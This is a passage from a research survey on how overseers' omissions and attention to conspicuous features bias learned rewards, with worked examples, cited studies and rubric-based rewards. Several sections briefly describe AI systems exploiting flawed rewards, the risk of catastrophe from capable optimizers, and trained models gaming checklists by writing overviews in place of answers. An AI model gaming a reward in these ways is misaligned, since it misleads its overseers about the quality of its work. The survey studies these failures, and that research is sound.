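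They also tested both kinds of inference on demonstrations from 60 people playing a grid game. The literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately even from people who knew they were teaching, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 30 percent of these teachers behaved more like the model of a non-teacher. The proof compares two mistakes but doesn't establish how often each occurs, so a pragmatic learner could still be the better choice if nearly all overseers omitted features deliberately.

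### Trainers whose silence means different things

People can also mean opposite things by saying nothing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had participants train a cartoon dog to chase away rats by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing after each move. Their first two studies, which deliberately included people with experience of training dogs, covered 227 sessions. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes, so silence suggested that the dog was wrong. Silence suggested the opposite in 6 sessions, because the trainer punished mistakes and ignored correct moves. Trainers usually responded to both in 93 sessions and rarely responded to either in the remaining 3.

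Let $\mu_+$ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after a move they consider correct, $\mu_-$ the chance after one they consider wrong, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that they misjudge the move. Then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ +\varepsilon\mu_-,$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu_+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu_-.$$

For a trainer who mostly gives rewards, with $\mu_+=0.1$, $\mu_-=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct move and 0.86 after an incorrect one. A learner that started with even odds should conclude from silence that the move had a 14 percent chance of being correct. If the values of $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ were swapped, that chance would be 86 percent.

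Loftin and colleagues simulated this kind of reward-focused trainer in a more complicated task and measured how long different learners took to identify the right behavior:

| How the learner interpreted silence | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Knew that it meant "wrong" | 65 |
| Inferred its meaning during training | 69 |
| Ignored it | 153 |
| Assumed that it meant "right" | Usually failed to learn |

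Ignoring the trainer's silence more than doubled the training time, and misinterpreting it usually prevented learning. A learner that inferred what silence meant did almost as well as one given the meaning in advance. It inferred this by checking how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves in situations where explicit rewards and punishments had already identified the correct move. With real trainers, it learned the complete behavior in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a learner that ignored silence.

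The meaning of silence can also change during training. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them as the dog improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) calls this "diminishing returns" and recommends the strategy because it saves the trainer effort. A learner that still took silence as criticism would start to unlearn correct behavior.

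These trainers gave no response to an entire action, whereas an overseer who writes "clearer" has responded but left out one feature. That omission is harder to interpret because the overseer may not have considered the feature at all. A learner could still use the same approach and estimate what an overseer's omissions mean from cases where it has other evidence of what the overseer values.

### Learning importance and the chance of mention together

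A learner for overseers' comments would need to estimate how important each feature is separately from how likely the overseer is to mention it. Suppose an overseer mentions accuracy with probability $r$ if it is important to them and probability $s$ if it isn't. A comment that omits accuracy multiplies the odds that it is important by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-s}.$$

If the learner starts with even odds and $s$ is 5 percent, one omission has the following effect:

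| Chance of mentioning accuracy if it is important | Probability that it is important after an omission |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 5% | 50% |

The top row represents Peng and colleagues' method, which treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant. The bottom row represents the literal learner, for which an omission changes nothing. The right setting for each feature could be anywhere between the two, perhaps near the top for an obvious feature such as length and near the bottom for a missing age limit.

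With a 20 percent chance of mention, ten independent comments that omit accuracy would lower the probability that it is important from 50 to 15 percent. But an overseer who never checks facts will omit accuracy every time for the same reason, so their tenth omission adds no evidence to their first. The learner therefore has to estimate each overseer's habits instead of treating every comment as independent evidence.

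One way to model those habits is

$$P(\text{mention } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,|w_k d_k|+c\,s_k-g\,q_k)}}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the importance of feature $k$, $d_k$ is how much the two outputs differ on it, and $s_k$ is how conspicuous it is. The term $q_k$ is how likely the overseer thinks the reader is to have the feature covered already. The constant $a$ sets how readily the overseer mentions any feature, including those that had no influence on the choice. If people mention whatever comes to mind first, $c$ should be large. If they mention what the reader needs to know, $g$ should be large. If they reconstruct their reasons afterwards, $b$ may be close to zero, and even the features they name would be weak evidence of importance.

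Comments alone can't separate these quantities, so the learner needs data in which one of them changes and the others don't.

People's choices can supply some of the information they leave unmentioned. Lin and colleagues found that people kept mentioning the same few features of flights, while the flights they asked for kept providing new information about all the features. A learner that used both sources picked the best flight from new sets 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for one that used only what people said about their preferences and 52.8 percent for one that used only which flight they wanted. If overseers consistently choose accurate summaries but rarely mention accuracy, the learner can infer that they are unlikely to mention it even when they care about it.

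Overseers' choices don't help when they miss an error, so comparisons without comments can also mislead a learner. Developers could then estimate the importance of accuracy by pointing out known errors to half of the overseers, and estimate $c$ by making the same errors more conspicuous to some of the rest. To estimate $g$, they could tell some overseers that the system already checks facts and others that it assumes nothing. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment of this kind by Cederborg and colleagues (2015), who told trainers that the learner would interpret silence as either approval or disapproval. The learner had to adjust its interpretation to perform well.

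Developers also shouldn't judge such a learner by how well it predicts comments. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behavior better and still be worse at inferring their goals. In their example, one model makes the observed behavior four times as probable as another does. But when each model is used to infer goals from that behavior, the first gives the full set of true goals a probability of 12.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the second. Similarly, learning that overseers constantly write about length could improve a model's predictions of their comments without improving its estimate of how much they value accuracy. A better test is whether the weight it gives accuracy predicts what overseers choose when the options differ only in accuracy and the overseers know about the difference. For features that developers haven't tested this way, ignoring omissions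 is safer. Ignoring them slowed learning in Loftin and colleagues' simulations, but the learner still found the right behavior.

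## How comparisons based on conspicuous features distort a learned reward

Developers who distrust overseers' comments could train only on the overseers' choices, but this works only if overseers consider every important feature when they choose. If they go by whatever differs most between the two outputs, their choices leave features out, just as their comments do.

### Judging each pair on what stands out

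Bower and Balzano model this by changing which features enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $\tau(A,B)$ be the set of features that stand out when someone compares A with B. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{k\in\tau(A,B)} w_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})\Big)}.$$

The weights are the same for every pair, but the sum includes only the features in the set. Bower and Balzano assume that someone who could rank all the options at once would use every feature, so they treat the ranking by full weighted sums as the true one.

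To choose the set, they calculate the variance of the two options' values for each feature and keep the $t$ features with the largest variance. With only two values, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so these are the features on which the options differ most. This selection doesn't use the weights, so it can leave out a very important feature.

Bower and Balzano's main example comes from a 2017 study by Kaufman and colleagues, who showed people the outlines of American legislative districts and asked which was more compact. People chose district A over B 100 percent of the time, B over C 67 percent, and A over C only 70 percent. Under the ordinary formula, people should choose A over C even more reliably than A over B, because they usually choose B over C. Bower and Balzano suggest that A differs conspicuously from the other two in how far its outline bends inwards, while B and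 C look so similar that people have to consider all their features. This can't fully explain the results, because the same difference stands out whether A is compared with B or with C. Some other feature must have affected one of those comparisons more than the other.

They then fitted the model to 5,150 such choices, covering 94 pairs of districts described by 27 features. They tested it by comparing its ranking with people's rankings of whole sets of districts, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The model did better than the ordinary formula on six of seven test sets, scoring 0.48 against 0.20 on one and 0.42 against 0.06 on another. The best version used two of the 27 features for each pair. People had also ranked the districts in 20 of the pairs, and for four of these pairs the majority favored one district in the direct comparison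 and the other in the rankings.

This is decent evidence that people use fewer features when they see only two options, but five of the seven test sets came from the same four students. A neural network that used all the features for every pair did nearly as well on several test sets and better on one, so the ordinary formula may have done badly partly because a simple weighted sum suits these features poorly.

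The model had no advantage on a second dataset, in which people judged which of two shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. On this dataset, the best versions of the model used more than half of the 990 image features on average. People may be less distracted by irrelevant differences when the question names the quality to judge.

### Length against accuracy

Suppose an overseer likes detailed summaries and would, on reflection, give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3.

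| | Length | Accuracy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Summary B | 1 | 3 | 10 |

An overseer who considers both features prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27 percent. The summaries differ by 5 points on length and 2 on accuracy. If the overseer judges only by the larger difference, which is length, the probability rises to $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or more than 99 percent, even though accuracy matters to them as much as before.

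Now suppose length is the largest difference in every pair the overseer sees. An ordinary learner assumes that all the features affected every choice. Weights of 1 for length and 0 for accuracy reproduce the overseer's choice probabilities exactly, so with enough data the learner converges on them. The exception is a dataset in which the accuracy gap is always the same multiple of the length gap, because the effects of the two features then can't be separated. Peng and colleagues' swapping method can also give accuracy a weight of zero, but here the error arises without any comments, and collecting more choices makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

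A learner that accounts for the selection rule does better, in a sense. Accuracy never enters its formula, so weights of 0, 3 and −3 all fit the choices equally well, which correctly implies that the data can't determine the weight. Developers could easily miss this because, like many others, Bower and Balzano add a penalty on large weights when they fit real data. That penalty sets an undetermined weight to zero, so both learners would give accuracy a weight of zero.

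Each pair of options gives a list of the gaps between them, with zero for every feature that the rule skips. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are identifiable, meaning that unlimited choices would reveal them, if and only if these lists span the whole space of features. In the example, lists of the form (length gap, accuracy gap) might be $(5,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(8,0)$. These all lie on one line, so the choices can reveal only the weight on length.

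A pair matched on length adds a list such as $(0,1)$, which is off the line, so the lists span both dimensions. With a true weight of 3, overseers again choose the more accurate of two such summaries 95 percent of the time, and a learner can infer the weight from that share. Under this rule the match needn't be exact, as long as the summaries differ more on accuracy than on length.

A handful of such pairs won't be enough in practice. If accuracy decides one comparison in a hundred, 10,000 comparisons contain only about 100 that carry information about its weight. Adding matched pairs to the training data does little for a learner that doesn't account for the selection rule. When preferences are weak, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is close to an ordinary least-squares fit, so if one pair in ten is matched, and accuracy gaps are equally large in both kinds of pair and unrelated to length,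 the learned weight is about a tenth of the true one, or 0.3. Developers would do better to estimate the weight from the matched pairs alone.

### What the selection rule assumes

Bower and Balzano assume that the learner already knows which features people used in each comparison, and they leave learning this from data to future work. On real data, they choose only the number of features, $t$, by trying different values on a separate set of rankings. In simulations where people judged on one feature, a learner that assumed a different number made much larger errors.

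The rule also depends on units. If the lengths of 6 and 1 are in hundreds of words, the summaries differ more in length than in accuracy. In thousands of words, the lengths become 0.6 and 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.5, and the rule selects accuracy instead. The predicted winner changes from A to B, although the summaries are the same. The ordinary formula doesn't have this problem, because a larger weight makes up for the smaller numbers. Bower and Balzano remove the dependence on units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but this doesn't guarantee that a typical difference in accuracy is as easy to see as a typical difference in length.

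The size of a numerical gap is a poor measure of what people notice when the difference is hidden. For example, omitting an age limit from a medical summary might create a gap in accuracy far larger than any other difference between the two summaries. The rule would then predict that accuracy decides the overseer's choice, even though the overseer never noticed the omission.

### Hidden differences

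Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this case by letting attention vary from pair to pair. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one output over the other is

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the overseer would see on full reflection, $\beta$ is how much of that difference gets through, and $\eta$ is a tendency unrelated to it, such as picking whichever answer looks more familiar. If overseers split evenly between two summaries and have no such tendency, the summaries may be about equally good, so that $\Delta$ is near zero. Or one may be much better in a way that nobody noticed, so that $\beta$ is near zero. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as near-equal value.

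Low attention also makes each choice much less informative. Suppose one summary is better by 3 points and developers want at most a 5 percent chance of picking the wrong one. By Xing's lower bound, they need at least about 36 comparisons when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 3,600 when it is 0.01.

Uneven attention can cause a learned reward to rank outputs incorrectly even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example of Xing's, A is the best of three outputs and C is the worst, and the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the other two differences. If people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent of the time, the fitted reward puts B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margins over B and C.

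We can't infer from choices alone how much attention people paid. Xing proves that any reward fits any set of choice probabilities if the tendencies $\eta$ can vary between pairs. A learner that estimates attention and reward together therefore also needs experiments, just as one that learns from comments does.

One partial check is to look for cycles. If a single score for each option explains the choices, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could have arisen because the votes combine different people and questions.

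Passing this test wouldn't be reassuring either. If length decides every comparison, the choices contain no cycles, because scoring each summary by its length explains them all. The test can detect uneven attention, but not a feature that overseers always ignore.

### Treating the distortion as label noise

Another approach treats the overseer's choices as correct labels that are occasionally flipped. Earlier methods mostly assumed that every label was equally likely to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data typically depend on what people are judging, and recent work tries to model this dependence.

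*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests its method on labels that are most likely to be wrong when two answers have similar reward scores. That makes sense for close calls, but a conspicuous difference can mislead people even when one answer is far better. Suppose one summary has length 9 and accuracy 0, and another has length 1 and accuracy 5. With the same weights as before, they are worth 9 and 16. The summaries differ by 8 in length and 5 in accuracy, so an overseer who judges on the largest difference still picks the worse one almost every time.

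Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flipping probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair from features such as the answers' lengths. If $p$ is the true probability of a preference, the observed one is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

When the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels in one dataset, a small model trained with this correction still agreed with clean test labels 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for standard training. But they generated the flips from a formula of the same general kind that the method fits. Their proof that training recovers the correct flipping probabilities also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences accurately, which conspicuous features prevent.

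In the length example, judging on length alone replaces the overseer's preference with a different and much stronger one, so flipping doesn't quite describe it. The true probability of preferring A was 27 percent, so the formula can produce observed probabilities only between 27 and 73 percent, and no value of $\varepsilon$ gives 99 percent.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares the effects of several kinds of labeling error on simulated robots that learn to walk or run from comparisons of their movements. A program labeled each comparison correctly, and the researchers flipped some of the labels before training. The learning method, RIME, tries to detect wrong labels by how strongly they contradict the reward model's predictions. The table gives the final scores, averaged over five runs, when 30 percent of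 the labels were wrong.

| Labels the researchers flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differed greatly in the force on the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored about equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Errors on pairs with a large difference in force most closely resemble the errors salience would cause. They did less damage than random errors for one robot and somewhat more for the other two, though scores varied too much between runs for the smaller gaps to mean much. Li and colleagues suspect that such errors are sometimes easy to detect because they follow a simple pattern. Detection can work while most labels are still right. But if overseers made the same mistake nearly every time, the reward model would learn the mistake, and the correct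 labels would contradict its predictions.

Methods with no error detection often outperformed RIME, which came first in only 6 percent of the conditions on HalfCheetah. A method built for random errors may therefore not handle systematic ones. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which of these errors real overseers make.

Li and colleagues also used an AI model to compare images from a task that involves balancing a pole. The smallest version they tried was wrong 46 percent of the time, yet the system it trained did far better than one trained with the same share of random errors. Most of its mistakes were on images that looked alike, where the wrong choice did little harm. The advantage didn't appear with two larger versions, but they ran each of those only once. The damage therefore depends less on how often overseers err than on how much worse the option they chose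 was.

### Optimizing a reward that leaves something out

A reward with no weight on accuracy becomes harmful only when a system starts to maximize it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. The system has a fixed reward function that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes, and it keeps optimizing until it can't raise the reward any further.

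The first proof shows that if the system settles anywhere, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could get a higher reward by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

Their example is a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the service starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

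| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training helps at first because revenue and engagement started so low, but it eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The loss here is modest because the omitted attributes can't go below zero.

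Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. If, for every level of value, however low, the possible states of the world that reach it form a bounded set, then fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward eventually takes total value below any such level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the boundedness condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or uses more resources than the last. The converse also holds, so without this condition some incomplete rewards escape the guaranteed loss.

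These assumptions are stronger than what usually holds in RLHF. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting behavior stops the system from optimizing the reward without limit. Writing a clearer summary needn't use up anything that accuracy requires. Real reward models also learn from many kinds of comparison, so they probably give some weight to most of the important features. Even a small weight helps. If the recommendation service gave diversity and well-being a weight of 0.2 each instead of zero, it would end with a total value of about 16.6 instead of 14.1.

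### When an omission is harmless

An omission does little harm if the omitted attribute matters less than the rewarded ones. The overseer in the earlier example gives length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3. If each extra point in one lowers the other by a point, a system that starts with summary B, worth 10, and maximizes length alone will reach length 4 and accuracy 0, worth only 4. A system that maximizes accuracy alone will reach length 0 and accuracy 4, which raises the summary's value to 12 even though the reward omits length.

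Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resources it uses. A reward built from the most sensitive attributes is sure to improve the outcome if the changes are small enough and the system lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps it raise a rewarded one. The changes must be small because sensitivities shift. For example, once the summary is accurate enough, another point of accuracy may matter less than a little more detail, and someone then has to revise the reward.

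The harm from salience therefore depends on whether overseers notice the features that currently matter most. If they do, the learned reward is a good guide for a while, and regular rounds of new feedback can keep it that way. If they notice length when accuracy matters three times as much, training can make answers worse from the first step.

Omissions are also harmless if the system can't change the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in reward is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard, since developers would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Combining this protection with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome in their model, but only if the person can always identify the most and least sensitive attributes. An overseer who judges by what stands out can't do that reliably.

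*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of policy gradient, the usual way of training a language model on a reward, which makes outputs more likely when they score above average. In this analysis, overrating an output hardly affects training if the system almost never produced that output before training. For example, a reward model that ignores invented dosages would do little damage to a system that practically never invents them. But the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, and the rarity it requires grows exponentially with the length of that training.

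They also prove that some scoring errors help. Training can stall on mediocre outputs that the system already produces often, so scoring those outputs too low can speed up progress towards better ones. Overlooking a mistake in a summary usually does the opposite, since it makes the summary score too high.

The system's capability also matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed reward have been benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any fixed reward based on outcomes will end in catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. It is hard to know where to set that limit. In the recommendation example, developers should stop when the total value reaches 20, but the reward keeps rising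 after that, from 10 to 14.1, so developers who watch only the reward would see no reason to stop.

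## Whether better questions correct the bias

Overseers can't give weight to a feature they never think of, so an obvious remedy is to ask them better questions before training begins. Researchers have tried headings, warnings, checklists, rankings and AI-written critiques. A good question should remind people of features that matter to them without steering them towards features that don't, and the reward that developers build from the answers should train a better system. Studies of how to question people rarely go on to train a system, while studies that train systems on lists of criteria usually take the lists from experts or from another AI.

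### Asking for more

Bond and colleagues found that business students listed fewer than half of their relevant objectives, then asked people why this happens. Ninety-four students listed what mattered to them in buying a poster, then ticked the relevant items on a list of 36. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation for what they had missed, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and 36 percent said they hadn't thought hard enough. They gave these explanations after the fact, so they may only be plausible guesses.

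Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the objectives for choosing a business school into four groups. Students listed an average of 2.60 objectives from the group they drew on most and 0.58 from the group they drew on least, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected if recall ignored the groups. But Bond and colleagues had ranked each student's groups by how many objectives the student listed, which makes the top group look overrepresented even if recall is random. Students listed six of about 14 relevant objectives. Picking six at random from 14, in groups of 3, 3, 4 and 4, gives an average of 2.5 from the top group and 0.6 from the bottom one, so chance could produce nearly the whole pattern.

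Their experiments are more informative. In one, 158 MBA students used one of three versions of a page to list their objectives for choosing a program, then ticked the relevant items on a master list.

| What the page contained | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five headings, such as "personal costs" | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 12.2, including the examples | 10.8 |

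The headings made students' lists longer but no more complete. Bond and colleagues conclude that students with headings wrote more specific objectives. The examples made the lists less complete, as the group that saw them missed more objectives than either of the other groups. Students who saw no examples still listed 2.24 of the four example objectives, so a fair count for the group that saw them is about 10.5 objectives. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The four examples were also much alike, with three about reputation or ranking and one about the quality of marketing courses. A comment box with the prompt "for example, clarity or tone" might likewise make an overseer less likely to think of accuracy.

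Warning people that their lists were probably incomplete worked better. In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives on the first attempt.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
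|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Four out of five students added nothing in response to the plain invitation to review, which is similar to the "anything else?" at the end of many feedback forms. Adding headings to the warning had little further effect, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

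Students rated the added objectives 7.23 out of 9 for importance, almost the same as the original ones at 7.28. This suggests that the requests recovered important omissions, though some students may have rated their additions highly because the warning told them that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list. The students who received no warning rated their additions higher than their original objectives, at 8.41 compared with 7.37, but there were only six of them.

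The table also counts what students wrote, and the experiment with headings shows that a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. Even after the most successful requests, students later recognized many more relevant objectives on the master list. A better measure comes from 20 doctoral students who listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again with headings. On average, they added 4.5 objectives, which covered 2.9 relevant items missing from their first lists. They still missed about 43 percent of their relevant objectives. Every student got the headings, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from having a second try.

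Setting a target number of items could backfire when overseers give feedback on a particular output. A person choosing an internship nearly always has more objectives to find, but a good summary might have only two faults, and an overseer who must name nine more will start to quibble. It would be safer to set the target for criteria, by asking what any summary of the paper should get right.

### How a list steers the answer

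Showing people a full list of considerations recovers more than any request to think harder, but a list also limits what people mention. In survey experiments from around 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed that people readily choose listed answers that few of them volunteer when the question is open, and seldom give answers that the list leaves out. A list can therefore remind overseers of accuracy while discouraging them from mentioning anything it omits, much as the pruned fault trees led people to neglect the missing causes.

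How finely a list divides a feature also matters. Weber and colleagues reported in 1988 that people give an attribute more total weight when the question splits it into parts. Scoring lists can have this problem even if people's judgements don't change. Suppose a list awards 1 point for stating the age limit in the medical paper and 0.7 for clarity. Summary B, which states the limit but is stiff, beats summary A, which is clear but omits the limit, by 1 to 0.7. Replacing "clear" with "uses plain words" and "gets to the point", worth 0.7 each, makes A win by 1.4 to 1. Style is easy to describe in many small ways, so it may gain weight on long lists simply because it takes up more items.

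Asking for reasons may also change the preference itself. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students who analyzed why they liked or disliked several jams gave ratings that agreed less with expert tasters' ratings. Expert opinion is a debatable standard for jam, and the result may not apply to judging a summary that is plainly false. Still, developers can easily check whether this happens by recording an overseer's choice before and after asking for reasons.

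### Ranking and trading off

People asked to rate features on a scale tend to say that everything matters. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) introduces a method that makes them choose. Participants rank the features, then divide 100 points between two at a time, according to how much they would value moving from the worst level of each to the best, such as from 2 megapixels to 5. Naming the two levels makes clear how much each feature varies.

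With 12 features there are 66 possible pairs, so the method picks the most useful ones. It starts with the features ranked first, middle and last, and estimates the rest by assuming that importance falls evenly between them. It then asks about the middle of whichever gap could hide the largest total error,

$$\frac{(W_{\text{top}}-W_{\text{bottom}})\times m}{2},$$

where $W_{\text{top}}$ and $W_{\text{bottom}}$ are the estimated weights at either end of the gap and $m$ is the number of features inside it. One camera buyer's answers gave resolution a weight of 21.4, battery life 8.5 and video 0.7. Four features lay between resolution and battery life, for a possible error of 25.8, and five lay between battery life and video, for a possible error of 19.5. The next questions were therefore about the feature halfway between resolution and battery life, which was price.

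Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method by having people rank cameras in sets of four. It correctly predicted the top choice 61 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 45 percent for three established methods and 25 percent for guessing. With only its ranking step and one trade-off question, the method reached 52 percent, and with five questions it did as well as with the full set. They report a similar advantage for laptops with 14 features.

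This is the clearest evidence that the form of a question can improve the weights people give. But it can't help with a feature that isn't in the ranking. Netzer and Srinivasan chose the 12 camera features from an earlier survey of what people found important. An overseer could rank clarity, brevity and tone carefully and still give the age limit no weight. Splitting a feature is also still a problem, because each part takes its own place in the ranking.

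### From a list to a reward

A list of criteria becomes a reward when a language model checks each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between questions with long and short lists. In their medical data, one question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but an essential criterion is to recommend about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. An overseer without medical training would probably be satisfied with an answer that did the arithmetic neatly and recommended 780.

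Researchers trained a small open model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| An AI's overall rating of the answer | 23.9% |
| An AI's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
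| A list that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A list that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Lists of criteria clearly helped. An AI wrote better lists when it had a good answer to work from, so AI systems also leave out criteria that matter. But HealthBench can't show which criteria the physicians forgot, because it uses their lists as the standard.

In further tests, cutting the list to its essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 percent, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. These gaps are small and come without error margins, but they suggest that developers with limited time should look for missing criteria before refining the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also got worse results from a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response contains correct information", than from lists written for each question. For the medical summary, "says that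 the drug helped patients under sixty" would be a more useful item than "accurate".

The model that checks the list can add its own bias. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96 percent of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the incorrect feedback. If a checker behaved this way with summaries, a summary that stated the age limit would pass that item 96 percent of the time, and a summary that omitted it would pass at least 75 percent of the time. The average difference between their scores on the item would be about 0.2 points instead of 1, so the item would have only a fifth of the influence that its weight suggests.

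Developers have kept using such lists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes them spreading even to problems with checkable answers, where they can also be used to assess the reasoning.

### Finding criteria in the outputs

Some methods use the outputs themselves to look for missing criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of having an AI write a checklist for a user's request. In the first, the AI sees only the request. In the second, it also sees several responses of varying quality and lists the ways a response could fail. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, a model met every requirement 71.4 percent of the time before training, 72.8 percent after training with the first kind of checklist, and 75.3 percent after training with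 the second. The second kind also did better on another test, and a third test showed no real difference.

The trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. The checklists also identified the safer of two responses only 71 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent or more for two ordinary reward models. The researchers hadn't designed the checklists for safety, but the result makes sense if users take safety for granted and don't ask for it.

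*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps adding criteria during training. It starts with a list that people wrote for each request. At each step, an AI compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the model in training and one from an earlier version, and adds a weighted criterion for any difference the list doesn't cover.

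They also prove a limit on the harm from what a list leaves out. Let $w_I$ be the weights of the omitted criteria. If $g_U$ is the direction in which training would change the model under the true reward, and $g_R$ the direction under the incomplete one, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \;\le\; K\sum_{k}|w_{I,k}|,$$

where $K$ depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to small changes in its settings. The reason is simple. Each omitted criterion is either met or not, so leaving it out can change a response's reward by no more than its weight. What counts is the total weight of the omissions, not their number. One omitted criterion with a weight of 3 can do as much harm as 15 with a weight of 0.2. The formula gives only a maximum, and an omitted criterion does no harm at all if every response meets it.

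On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses with those of another model, training on the human-written lists alone gave a win rate of 46.4 percent. Adding criteria during training raised it to 54.0 or 55.0 percent, depending on which earlier version supplied the comparisons. After correcting for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 31.5 or 30.4 percent, so longer responses probably account for much of the gain. Scores on human-written lists not used in training also rose, from 61.0 to about 63 percent for general requests. Comparing pairs of responses to find criteria worked better than having the AI examine one response at a time, which gave a win rate of 48.1 percent on AlpacaEval.

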